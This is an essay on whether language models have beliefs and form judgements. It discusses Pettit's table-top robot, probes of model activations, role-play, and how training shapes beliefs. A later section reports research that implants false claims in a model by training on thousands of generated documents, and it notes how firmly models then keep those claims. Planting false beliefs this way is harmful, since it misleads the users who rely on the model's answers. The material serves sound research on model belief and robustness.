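# Whether an Artificial System Can Form Judgements

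## The difference between having a belief and forming a judgement

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is a state in which a creature or system takes the world to be a certain way, however that state arose. A judgement is a belief that a subject forms by considering the evidence for and against it. In *Sticky judgement and the role of rhetoric*, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit (2009) use this difference to separate two kinds of mind. They introduce the difference with a small robot that moves about on a table top, finds fallen cylinders and sets them upright. They allow that such a robot may have beliefs and a goal, but deny that it makes judgements.

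### Why the robot has beliefs but does not judge

The case for granting the robot beliefs is easiest to follow in *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023), where the robot here deals with glasses, cups and bottles. Its receptors scan the table continually. When an object is lying on its side, the robot has to wheel over to it, grasp it and lever it up, and the right movements depend on the object's size, shape, distance and direction. Something inside the robot must therefore change with each new scene, and the changed state must keep steering the wheels and levers until the object stands. Pettit calls any state with that role a representation, whatever it is made of.

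A sunflower also moves reliably towards an end, keeping itself turned to the sun. Pettit thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent, because the only variation it copes with is in the angle of the light. He draws no exact line, but an agent has to cope with variations that are "more significant, intuitively" than the sunflower's. This leaves room for argument about whether thermostats and similar devices are agents but not, he thinks, about whether the robot is.

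The robot can also fail in two ways. It may mistake a standing bottle for a fallen one under odd lighting, which is a fault in its beliefs, or it may register the bottle's position correctly and then knock it off the table, which is a fault in its actions. Describing the robot as having a single fixed reflex would not distinguish these failures, which is a fair reason to describe it as having two kinds of state, one for how things are and one for how they are to be. An *intentional agent*, then, is a system that pursues goals in light of its beliefs about its surroundings. Pettit requires only that it do so reliably in normal circumstances.

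Suppose a shadow makes an upright cylinder look fallen. The robot drives over to it, and if its receptors give a different reading at close range, the belief changes and the robot moves on. It never considers whether the first reading was good evidence. All its beliefs are about cylinders, so it has none about the claim that this cylinder is down, or about how far a reading in poor light supports that claim, and it has no desire to get such a question right. A designer could add a routine that triggers a second scan whenever two readings disagree. The robot would do its job better, but the routine alone would not show that it had any beliefs about its readings, and how much more it would need is disputed.

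This verdict does not depend on what the agent is made of. In his 2019 lecture *Minds that speak decide about how to judge and what to think*, Pettit observed that an agent may pursue its purposes without ever acting to shape its own representations, for instance to find out whether something is so because a choice depends on it. He thinks most animals are like this. On Sean Carroll's *Mindscape* podcast in 2025, he said that a dog running about sees a rabbit and forms a belief, but makes no effort to form one. Pettit links that effort to language, but this link is contested. In *Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse*, a review of the book in which Pettit develops the view, O'Madagain (2026) cites experiments in which great apes seek more evidence when what they have seen conflicts.

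### Belief, credence and judgement

A *proposition* is what someone believes or asserts, and it can be true or false. For example, "the cylinder is on its side" expresses the same proposition in any language. On Pettit's account, to believe a proposition is to be reliably disposed to pursue one's goals as if it were true. Other philosophers require more than this, or something different. Beliefs and desires can also be about a proposition or a body of evidence, as when a juror believes that the case against the accused is weak. The robot lacks beliefs and desires of this kind, which are called *meta-propositional attitudes*.

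People hold many beliefs with less than full confidence. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Judgements do not seem to come in degrees. A driver asked whether this is the road home judges that it is, judges that it is not, or makes no judgement. On Pettit's account, the two fit together because someone can judge that something is so without being certain of it. She needs only enough confidence, given the consequences of being wrong, to be ready to act as she would if she were certain.

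Suppose a driver is deciding whether to stop and check that she is on the road home. Checking would take two minutes and would always reveal a mistake. If her credence that this is the road home is *c* and a wrong road would delay her by *L* minutes, the expected delay from driving on is (1 − *c*) × *L* minutes. If that is less than two minutes, she does best to drive on, as she would if she were certain. She therefore needs a credence above 0.8 if a wrong road would delay her by ten minutes, and above about 0.98 if it would delay her by two hours. So the same judgement, "this is the way home", can go with quite different degrees of confidence, and a driver with a credence of 0.9 may reasonably make it on one evening and hold back on another with no change in her evidence.

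The word "judgement" can mean either the event of forming a belief, which happens at a particular time, or the resulting belief, which lasts until something changes it. *Predication and Two Concepts of Judgment* (Reiland, 2019) likens the event to deciding, which is over in a moment, and the state to a decision, which stands until someone revises it. From here on, "judgement" means the event unless the context shows otherwise.

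People easily confuse having a belief with forming a judgement, and the confusion does harm when they are discussing machines. Two people may both believe that a bridge is closed, one because she weighed conflicting reports and the other because he saw the barrier as he drove up. Their beliefs may guide them in the same way afterwards, so an observer who looked only at the beliefs could not tell which person had formed a judgement. The observer would need to know how each belief came about, or what each person can now do with it.

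It is not entirely clear how judgement and belief are connected. Pettit holds that when a person judges carefully whether something is so, she is nearly certain to have the matching belief. But he leaves open whether the judging causes the belief, since attending to the data may cause both. The belief can also fail to match the judgement. Pettit mentions the casino in passing, presumably thinking of a gambler who judges that past spins of the wheel don't affect the next one but bets as if they did.

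### Beliefs that form by themselves

Most human beliefs form without judgement. McGeer and Pettit give the examples of a person who hears a sound and at once believes that it comes from the left, and a driver who takes the familiar route home, keeps track of the turnings and the traffic, and may remember almost nothing of it afterwards. Both respond to evidence. The listener's ears pick up differences in the sound between the two sides of the head, and the driver steers by what she sees through the windscreen. But neither attends to the evidence as evidence or directs the process. This is *automatic belief formation*, and in this respect the driver does no more than the robot does.

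Then one evening she loses her way and pulls over to study the landmarks. She wonders whether the church she sees is the one she normally passes, and if so, why it is on the wrong side of the road. She recalls that the town has two churches with similar towers, so the tower is weaker evidence than she had supposed. The river is better evidence, because there is only one. She concludes that she is north of the town. At each step, unlike on the earlier drive, she is asking whether a proposition is true and has beliefs about how strongly each observation bears on it. A *judgemental subject* is an intentional agent that can do this as well as form beliefs automatically.

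The driver can decide to make up her mind about where she is, but she cannot decide to believe that she is north of the town whatever the landmarks show. Pettit says that, in general, people can decide to form a belief on a question if the data permit, but cannot choose the answer. So a person judges on purpose, but she does not control the result in the way she controls raising her arm.

A person can also judge beliefs that she did not form by judgement. Someone who hears a voice and automatically believes that the speaker is to her left may then notice a hard wall on that side and wonder whether she heard an echo. She now treats her belief as a claim that needs support, finds the support weaker than it seemed, and either gives up the belief or looks for the speaker. The robot also eventually loses its mistaken belief about the shadowed cylinder, but only because a new reading replaces it.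 Nothing the robot could learn about shadows would lead it to doubt a reading it already had, unless a designer had built in that specific link.

A system may be capable of judgement even if a particular belief of its arose automatically, since most of people's beliefs arise that way too. But the system does have to exercise judgement in at least some cases. Showing that evidence changes its beliefs, even in the right direction, is not enough to establish this, because the robot passes that test without judging.

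The capacity to form judgements does not have to work very well, and a subject who has it may be stubborn, careless or frequently wrong. In the chapter where they drew the distinction, McGeer and Pettit mainly discuss people's shortcomings. They join the political theorist John Dunn in criticising the easy assumption that human beings can make themselves responsive to "the lightest breeze of reason". On this account, a machine may be right more often than any person and still form no judgements.

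### Other things that people call judgement

"Judgement" here means neither the ability to choose sensibly nor a court's ruling. A third use of the word causes more trouble because it comes from philosophy itself, and Reiland has clarified it with some care.

Many philosophers of language and mind use "judge" for the bare act of representing something as being some way. In this sense, someone who thinks of Arvo Pärt and attributes to him the property of being a composer has already judged that he is one. Reiland calls this *semantic* judging. He contrasts it with *epistemic* judging, the act of settling a question about how things are in light of one's evidence, which is close to what McGeer and Pettit mean by the word.

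On Reiland's view, semantic judging is part of every thought that has a proposition as its content, so even someone who is only guessing judges in this sense. Epistemic judging is a separate act, an alternative to guessing or hypothesising. A semantic judgement can go wrong only by being false, whereas an epistemic judgement can be true and still be faulty if the person had too little evidence for it. Unconscious mechanisms in perception can probably carry out semantic judging without the person doing anything, but epistemic judging is something the whole person does and is responsible for.

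If a mechanism that sorts and labels what the eyes take in can judge in the semantic sense, then a robot that classifies a cylinder as fallen may come close to doing so, and so may an image classifier. A writer who reports that a machine "judges" may mean only this, and may be right, but this does not settle the question about evidence. Reiland's epistemic sense also involves responsibility, which McGeer and Pettit's contrast between the robot and the driver does not obviously require.

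### Language models

Language models, the systems that now make the question pressing, are very different from the table-top robot. A *language model* is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it on a large amount of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word, and training adjusts the weights slightly so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. These probabilities are about text, and it would take further argument to show that they are also credences about the world. Developers usually then train the model to answer questions and carry out tasks by reinforcing the responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. When the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. It receives a *prompt*, the text of a question or instruction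 along with any documents supplied, and continues that text one fragment at a time, with each fragment becoming part of the input for the next. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this *chain of thought* also becomes input to what follows.

Evidence can affect a model through the training that sets its weights and through the prompt. Unlike the robot, a model can also produce sentences about evidence, such as that a witness is unreliable or a sample is too small, so McGeer and Pettit's conclusion about the robot does not automatically apply to it. But these sentences do not establish that the model has beliefs about evidence. People write such sentences constantly, and a network trained to continue human text would learn to write them with or without such beliefs.

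Someone deciding whether a particular system can form judgements therefore has several questions to answer, and the order matters. A system that cannot have beliefs cannot form them by judgement, and a test of judgement is of little use until it is clear what judgement requires.

1. Does the system have beliefs at all, or only outputs that people find convenient to describe that way?
2. When evidence changes the system, does training or some other automatic process account for the whole of the change?
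3. What must a system do to count as judging, and do ordinary people meet that standard? Do apes?
4. Can the system tell strong evidence from weak, and withhold a conclusion when the evidence is too thin?
5. Does its assessment of the evidence produce its conclusion, or does the assessment merely appear beside a conclusion with some other source?
6. Given the answers, what may people say about what the system believes, and how far may they rely on what it claims?

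## Deciding whether the system has beliefs at all

Only an intentional agent can be a judgemental subject, so the question of whether the system has beliefs comes first. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines an intentional agent much as Pettit does, but anyone applying the definition to a language model first has to decide what they are applying it to.

### The network, the conversation and the character

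A belief might belong to any of at least three things, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The *network* is the set of trained weights, which may serve thousands of people at once. A *conversation* is one run of that network on one growing text. The *character* is the speaker the text presents, usually a helpful assistant but possibly anyone a user asks for.

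Suppose a user asks a model to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882 and mentions that she has a train to catch at six. When she asks what light travels through, the character says the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists of Darwin's day accepted and later physicists abandoned. If she asks the same network the same question in a new conversation, it answers that there is no aether. So the character seems to believe in the aether and the network does not. The information about her train is in the conversation but not in the network, and it is lost when the conversation ends.

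It is harder to say what the conversation believes about the aether while the model is playing Darwin. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tried to measure this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, and their results come up below. A belief may also change within a conversation. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while, started several continuations from the same point, and compared the beliefs they could infer from each. They found that beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so it can be useful to credit a conversation with beliefs that the network as a whole lacks.

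For questions about judgement, the conversation is usually the right candidate for the system that judges. A model's weights don't normally change in use, so anything that assesses the evidence in a prompt has to do so during a conversation.

### What theories of belief imply for models

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had one of the most permissive views. We take what he called the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. He counted anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. Models do well by this standard, since we can often predict roughly how an assistant will respond to a request by assuming that it knows common facts and is trying to help.

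List expects many people to object that this makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), a paper in *Frontiers in Psychology*, Dennett answered that the stance works because behaviour has real patterns, which people would miss if they described only the mechanism. Others object that his view attributes beliefs to too many things. For example, people can predict a chess computer quite well by assuming that it wants to win, and Dennett was content to say that it has beliefs.

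Other philosophers think predictable behaviour is not enough, because a belief is an internal state that helps to cause behaviour, so a system could behave as if it had beliefs and have none. Jerry Fodor thought a belief involved an inner representation with parts that can recombine, so that anything able to think that the dog chased the cat could also think that the cat chased the dog. Researchers are still investigating whether models have representations of this kind. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum add features of human psychology, such as finding evidence against one's beliefs unpleasant. Models probably lack these features, but this may show only that they don't have *human* beliefs. *Three frameworks* compares the case to vision. Vertebrate and insect eyes detect light with different kinds of receptor, and a biologist interested in vision in general would not define it by the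 vertebrate kind.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that whether something has beliefs does not depend on what is deep inside it. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is anyone disposed to act and react as extraverts do, whatever their brain is like. However, he counts conscious experiences, such as surprise on finding out that one was wrong, among the relevant reactions, so something with no experiences would be a borderline believer at best. Since he does not expect people to agree any time soon on whether AI systems are conscious, he proposes a separate word, belief*, for the same pattern without the experiences.

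On his account, a model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on that claim when it is relevant to other questions, and rarely denies it or says it doesn't know. The model should also draw the obvious conclusions from the claim together with its other beliefs*, and keep doing all this unless it encounters evidence against the claim.

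Schwitzgebel found that models met these conditions for widely known facts but not in general. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, with atomic number 27, then listed iron as 26 and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. Newer models may do better, but the conditions are still useful because anyone can apply them to a particular claim without first deciding whether the model has a mind.

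The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has urged people to be careful with the word "believes". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) quotes his remark that a "bare-bones" model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. He thinks talk of belief becomes more compelling when the model is part of a larger system that can consult the world and correct itself by what it finds, though he would still want people to remember how different such a system is from a human being. He and his colleagues have also suggested treating a chatbot as playing a role, so that people can use the character's supposed beliefs to predict what the chatbot will do without taking those beliefs literally.

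Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the remark about prediction confuses what training rewards with how the network achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do so. Similarly, a network that has to predict text about geography may do it partly by representing where places are. This seems to me to answer the argument from prediction, but it shows only that beliefs are possible, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have none.

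The role-play suggestion faces a problem because actors have beliefs of their own, which explain how they stay in character. If nothing behind the chatbot's character has beliefs, something else has to explain the character's consistency. *Three frameworks* allows that a large stock of human writing might be enough to explain the behaviour of early models, which wandered from one voice to another. It finds this explanation less convincing for systems that take in new information, search the web and cooperate with other systems while keeping to the same goals.

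In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the opposite extreme, that ChatGPT has a full set of mental states. They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They then use assumptions about how mental states fit together to argue that it must have beliefs, desires and the rest. They also accuse sceptics of bad reasoning. They argue that the fact that a model predicts text does not show that it *just* predicts text, any more than Michael Jordan's being a basketball player shows that he is just a basketball player. They add that a model's blunders do not show that it has no mind, since children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no beliefs.

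These are fair criticisms of some sceptics, but the positive argument depends heavily on the opening observations. Cappelen and Dever spend a chapter defending this starting point, but a sceptic will say that whether ChatGPT understands the question is part of the dispute. And blunders can still be evidence that a system lacks a *particular* belief. A child who says that the shop is open and a minute later that it is shut clearly has a mind, but may have no settled belief about whether the shop is open.

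*Three frameworks* favours treating belief as a matter of degree. Even human beliefs vary a lot. Religious convictions are often bound up with feeling and identity, while a belief about where someone left their glasses comes and goes without much effect. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but they don't adjust their other beliefs to fit. So a state can be more or less like a typical belief in several respects, such as how it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs and how much feeling it carries.

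By these measures, a model's states would be much more like beliefs than a chess computer's, because they cover almost every subject people write about and can combine to yield new conclusions. They would be less like human beliefs because they lack feeling and because those that come from a conversation do not last. This partly answers the complaint that Dennett counted too many things as believers, but it leaves open how closely a state must resemble a human belief to count as one. For someone interested in judgement, a state's response to evidence matters far more than any feeling that comes with it.

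### What a belief inside a model would have to be like

In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone. Researchers can pay people in ways that reward honesty. Under the Brier rule, for example, a forecaster who announces a credence of *x* in a claim receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If her actual credence is *p*, she expects to receive *p*(1 − (1 − *x*)²) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²). The slope of this expression in *x* is 2(*p* − *x*), so her expected payment is highest when she announces exactly *p*. A model can't receive the money, and it is unclear that it would care. But researchers can see every number inside a model, and they have no such access to a person.

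As a network processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word at each stage of the computation. A *probe* is a much simpler program meant to extract information from these numbers. To build one for truth, researchers give the network many sentences that they know to be true or false and record the activations at the end of each. They then look for a weighted sum of the activations that is high for the true sentences and low for the false ones. Finally, they test the probe on new sentences. The probe's only input is the activations, so if it succeeds, the activations must contain information that separates the true sentences from the false ones in the test, though that information may not be about truth.

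Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements that a representation should meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief. One of these, *accuracy*, requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model ought to know the answers, since true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. But in any list of well-settled facts, other properties correlate with truth, such as being easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built an early probe that was over 80 per cent accurate on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when they gave the probe some training on other negated sentences. The probe had therefore not found a general representation of truth.

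*Coherence* requires the readings to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get about the same score as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a high score for a claim should go with a low score for its negation. The readings should also fit together for combinations, such as two claims joined by "and". Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. However, many things besides the model's own beliefs are also coherent, including what most Westerners believe.

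A representation has *uniformity* if researchers can read it in the same way on different subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. They could then fit a probe on subjects where they know the answers and use it on subjects where they don't. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since truth seemed to lie in different directions in the activations for positive and negative statements about cities. But uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers, and a model without it might still track the truth in a piecemeal way that is hard to read.

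Finally, *use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output. Researchers can test this by changing the activations. Suppose they shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella. That would be evidence that the model was using the representation as a belief. Such tests are hard to design in general, because the effect of a belief on the output depends on the system's goal. For example, true beliefs help a system deceive people as well as inform them.

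These standards are higher than Pettit's. The table-top robot cannot represent "and" or "not", so it would do badly on coherence, but Pettit grants it beliefs because its states steer it towards its goal. A model could likewise fall short on coherence and uniformity and still be an intentional agent of a limited kind. It would still have to meet the standard of use, because neither account counts a state as a belief if it steers nothing.

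### What recent experiments found

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied use in a setting similar to the robot's. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a nine-by-nine text grid, collect a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. At each of 3,194 decisions, the model wrote out some reasoning and chose one of four moves. Probes applied to its activations before the reasoning began correctly identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open in every position they had not been trained on. They identified the exact square only 35 per cent of the time, but were within one step of it 96 per cent of the time.

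Okcu and colleagues then asked whether the moves made sense given these decoded beliefs. They estimated from the model's choices how much it valued being in each position. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value the model gives up by making its actual move instead of the best move according to the decoded beliefs. On average the gap was 0.467 when they forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after it. Oddly, the decoded beliefs were vaguer after reasoning, so the improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the grid. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, and guessing at random among four moves would get 25 per cent.

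They also tried to change which move the model chose. Adding a sentence to its reasoning stating that its second-choice move was correct usually worked. It worked every time when the model assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it would eventually have made, and 62.5 per cent of the time even when that probability was 0.95 or more. Changing the activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same as an equally large push in a random direction.

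Okcu and colleagues say their results don't show that the model wasn't using the information in its activations, only that these particular changes did not reliably control the move. They also made the changes at a place where a probe could read how decided the model was, which is different from where it was on the grid or whether it had the key.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour may reveal more than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way the results of a social science experiment had gone. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds.

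They then assumed that all 16 outputs depended on a single number between 0 and 1, the model's credence, plus some random variation. They also required the relationship to keep the same direction, so that if a higher credence in kidney disease made a model more likely to recommend a test at one level, it could not make the model less likely to do so at another. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any behaviour. They inferred the number from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict its decisions, and then did the reverse.

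With highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, but they did much worse with less capable models. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted their method on two of the settings and tested it on the third. Allowing for a second hidden number made no detectable improvement. The best models also contradicted themselves much less often when the same decision was worded differently. Such contradictions were part of what had troubled Schwitzgebel.

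If a model relies on the same hidden number whenever the patient's illness matters, whether it is stating a probability, ordering a test or taking a bet, then that number does much of what a credence does, even if it merely summarises how ill the patient sounds. Dennett would require nothing more. A follower of Fodor would want evidence from inside the models, but Smolin and Wilder did not look there, and they considered only questions with two possible answers. Still, it is now harder to maintain that capable models give only unrelated answers to questions like these.

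*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) concerns probes that researchers fit only on cases where the model complies with its instructions. Such a probe can't distinguish the truth from the answer that the instructions prescribe, and it may fail on other cases even though a suitable probe could recover the truth from the model's activations. So a probe's failure may be due to the probe rather than the model.

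Sturgeon and colleagues used both questions and a probe to study characters like Darwin. They had Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. Given only a description of the character, the model always answered in character when asked for its name, birthplace and occupation. The researchers fitted a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They then looked at falsehoods the character would have believed, such as the claim about the aether.

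Even after the researchers trained the model further on 300 examples of the character's answers, the probe's scores for these falsehoods rose by only 0.05. When they inserted one of the claims as the model's own answer and then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed, the model defended the claim only 14 per cent of the time. Both the probe and the model's behaviour give little sign that the network has come to represent the aether as real, even though the character asserts that it exists.

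The role-play did have some effect inside the model, since falsehoods the character would have accepted scored higher on the probe than falsehoods on the same topics that he would have rejected. More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.124 and led the model to defend the claims 62 per cent of the time, so the gap between character and network may sometimes be narrower. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probe might track something close to truth rather than truth itself, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

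### Mistakes in reading the evidence

It is a mistake to infer what a model believes from a single answer, as people often do, and it would be a mistake even with a human. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne describes Ben, who hears that road works will close the bridge he takes to work. Ben tells anyone who asks that he'll have to go the long way round, but then sets off by his usual route without allowing extra time. Some philosophers hold that Ben believes what he says, while Marley-Payne thinks belief has more to do with action. Both sides are interested in what Ben is generally disposed to say or do, which one remark may not reveal.

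Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which their model seemed to behave like Ben, correctly reporting that a wall blocked a move and then making that move. However, the report and the move came from separate runs, which might simply have differed, as two conversations with the same network can. A researcher who wants to know whether a model believes something should ask in several ways, include tasks where the answer affects what the model does, and be clear about whether she is testing one conversation or many.

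A model may not use everything a probe can find, and assuming that it does is the other common mistake. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use that information when she tells someone her age. Similarly, a model's activations might carry information about whether a sentence is true that doesn't affect the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the belief had changed. If it does, that is good evidence that the model uses the information. If it doesn't, the researchers may have changed the wrong thing, or the model may have the same information somewhere else.

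## How training on evidence changes a model without judgement

If a language model has beliefs, most of them come from its training. The training text contains a great deal of evidence about the world, some good and some worthless, and a model that gives mostly true answers may look as if it had sorted one from the other. Following a single sentence through training makes it easier to see whether the model did so.

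### One training step

Suppose the sentence is "The old bridge closed in March". Given the first five words, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose only "March" and "May" are possible, and the model gives "March" a probability of 0.30.

The calculation is simplest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of one option's probability to the other's. The log-odds for "March" are ln(0.30/0.70), or −0.85. Log-odds of zero mean the two options are equally likely.

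The next word is "March". An ideal prediction would give it a probability of 1, so the error is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Training programs usually score a prediction by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and a lower score is better. As the log-odds increase, the score falls at a rate of 1 − *p*, which is the error. The program therefore raises the log-odds by the error multiplied by a chosen step size. With a step size of 1, the log-odds rise by 0.70 to −0.15, and the probability of "March" becomes 0.46. If the program uses the sentence again, the error is 0.54 and the probability rises to 0.60.

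In a real network, the log-odds depend on billions of weights. The program calculates how a small change to each weight would alter the score, then shifts all the weights slightly in the directions that lower it. The steps are much smaller than in the example, and the model has tens of thousands of fragments to choose from. The same weights also help produce other text, so a model trained on the sentence but not on the question may come to answer "March" if asked when the bridge closed.

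This calculation does not depend on whether the sentence is well supported. A reader who also thinks "March" is 30 per cent likely might know how often the writer gets such dates right. If he is right nine times in ten, then by Bayes' rule she should multiply the odds by 0.9/0.1, which raises her probability to 0.79. If he is right only half the time, his sentence is not evidence either way, and she should stay at 0.30. The training step raises the model's probability to 0.46 in both cases.

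A long series of training steps can have properties that no single step has, so training may be sensitive to the quality of evidence even if each step is not. Suppose a model learns to predict a coin that lands heads with frequency *q*, and currently gives heads a probability of *p*. With step size *s*, a head raises the log-odds of heads by *s*(1 − *p*) and a tail lowers them by *sp*. The average change per flip is *qs*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*sp*, which simplifies to *s*(*q* − *p*). This is positive when *p* is too low and negative when it is too high, so *p* drifts towards *q* and, if the steps are small, stays near it, even though the training rule never counts the flips.

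### Learning which sources to rely on

Training can even make a model respond to the reliability of a source. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion weights, on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string such as "xyz". Separate definitions linked each string to a person, and each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. One tag always marked correct definitions, and the other always marked wrong ones. If a correct definition linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" elsewhere in the training text fitted Cleopatra.

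In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new strings, with no questions and answers to confirm or refute them. It then answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. Since the tags meant nothing beforehand, the model must have learned in the first stage which tag was reliable. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

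Krasheninnikov and colleagues think part of the explanation is the direction in which training shifts the weights. After the first stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag shifted the weights in a direction closer to the one that training on the correct answers would have produced. The rule for updating the weights was the same, but a definition with the reliable tag now improved the answers more.

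They also looked for signs that the model recalled the source when it answered. A probe could not tell from the activations which tag had come with a given string when the definitions were in their usual format, but it could when the string came before the tag. So, at least in the usual format, the model is unlikely to have remembered that a definition came from a bad source and discounted it.

The effect vanished when the famous name came before the string that stood for it. In one test, definitions with a tag new to the model worked better than those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. They also reproduced the main effect in an image network that classifies handwritten digits, using a pattern of pixels at the top of the image as the tag. That network came to learn more from the reliable source, though few people would say it had beliefs about its sources.

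### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model can also reach a conclusion from evidence scattered across thousands of training examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on statements of how far and in which direction "City 50337" lay from well-known cities. City 50337 was Paris, but no example said so, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of it. They did the same for four other cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. They then asked the model which city each name stood for, with no examples in the prompt, and it answered correctly 56 per cent of the time on average. The model could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. Asked what people eat in the unnamed city, with foods from neighbouring countries as alternatives, it gave the right food an average probability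 of 57 per cent.

In another task, models learned from individual coin flips. A few memorable examples would not have been enough, because it takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models were not very accurate in absolute terms, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave that figure a higher probability than the others did. This difference let the researchers correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

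If the lost driver had worked out where she was from her distances to a dozen landmarks, she would have been forming a judgement. But she would have had that question in mind, whereas each of the model's training examples required only a distance or a direction. A plausible explanation is that the network could already estimate distances from Paris, so linking the new name to Paris reduced the error on thousands of examples at once. Small changes to the weights could then add up to that link, much as they add up to the right probability for a coin. Treutlein and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism inside the network, and they stress that the ability is unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated facts.

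### How firmly models hold what training implants

Training can implant falsehoods too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as fact. They then trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

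The model usually relied on the false claim in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It also mostly kept to the claim when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles. It maintained the claim through four rounds of argument with another model. Letting a different model reason at greater length before answering made almost no difference. Probes for truth mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false.

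The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A stricter probe, fitted to a smaller model, could also distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from true claims, though not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected traces of the artificial documents rather than disbelief.

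In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) found a much weaker effect on decisions. After training on false documents, their eight models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time when asked directly. But in a card game where the right choice depended on knowing capital cities, they made false choices only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. The variety of the documents may explain some of the difference between the studies. Slocum and colleagues found that more varied documents hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly increased the use of a claim in related tasks. A person can also say one thing and rely on another, but in the models the size of this gap seems to depend partly on how many different kinds of text repeated the claim, which has little to do with how well supported the claim was.

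### Training on text labelled false

Slocum and colleagues also varied how trustworthy the documents looked by attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody identifiable. The attribution made little difference, and stating the claim clearly and consistently mattered much more. This is consistent with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' result, because their reliable tag had only a small effect even though it had always been accurate in the model's own training.

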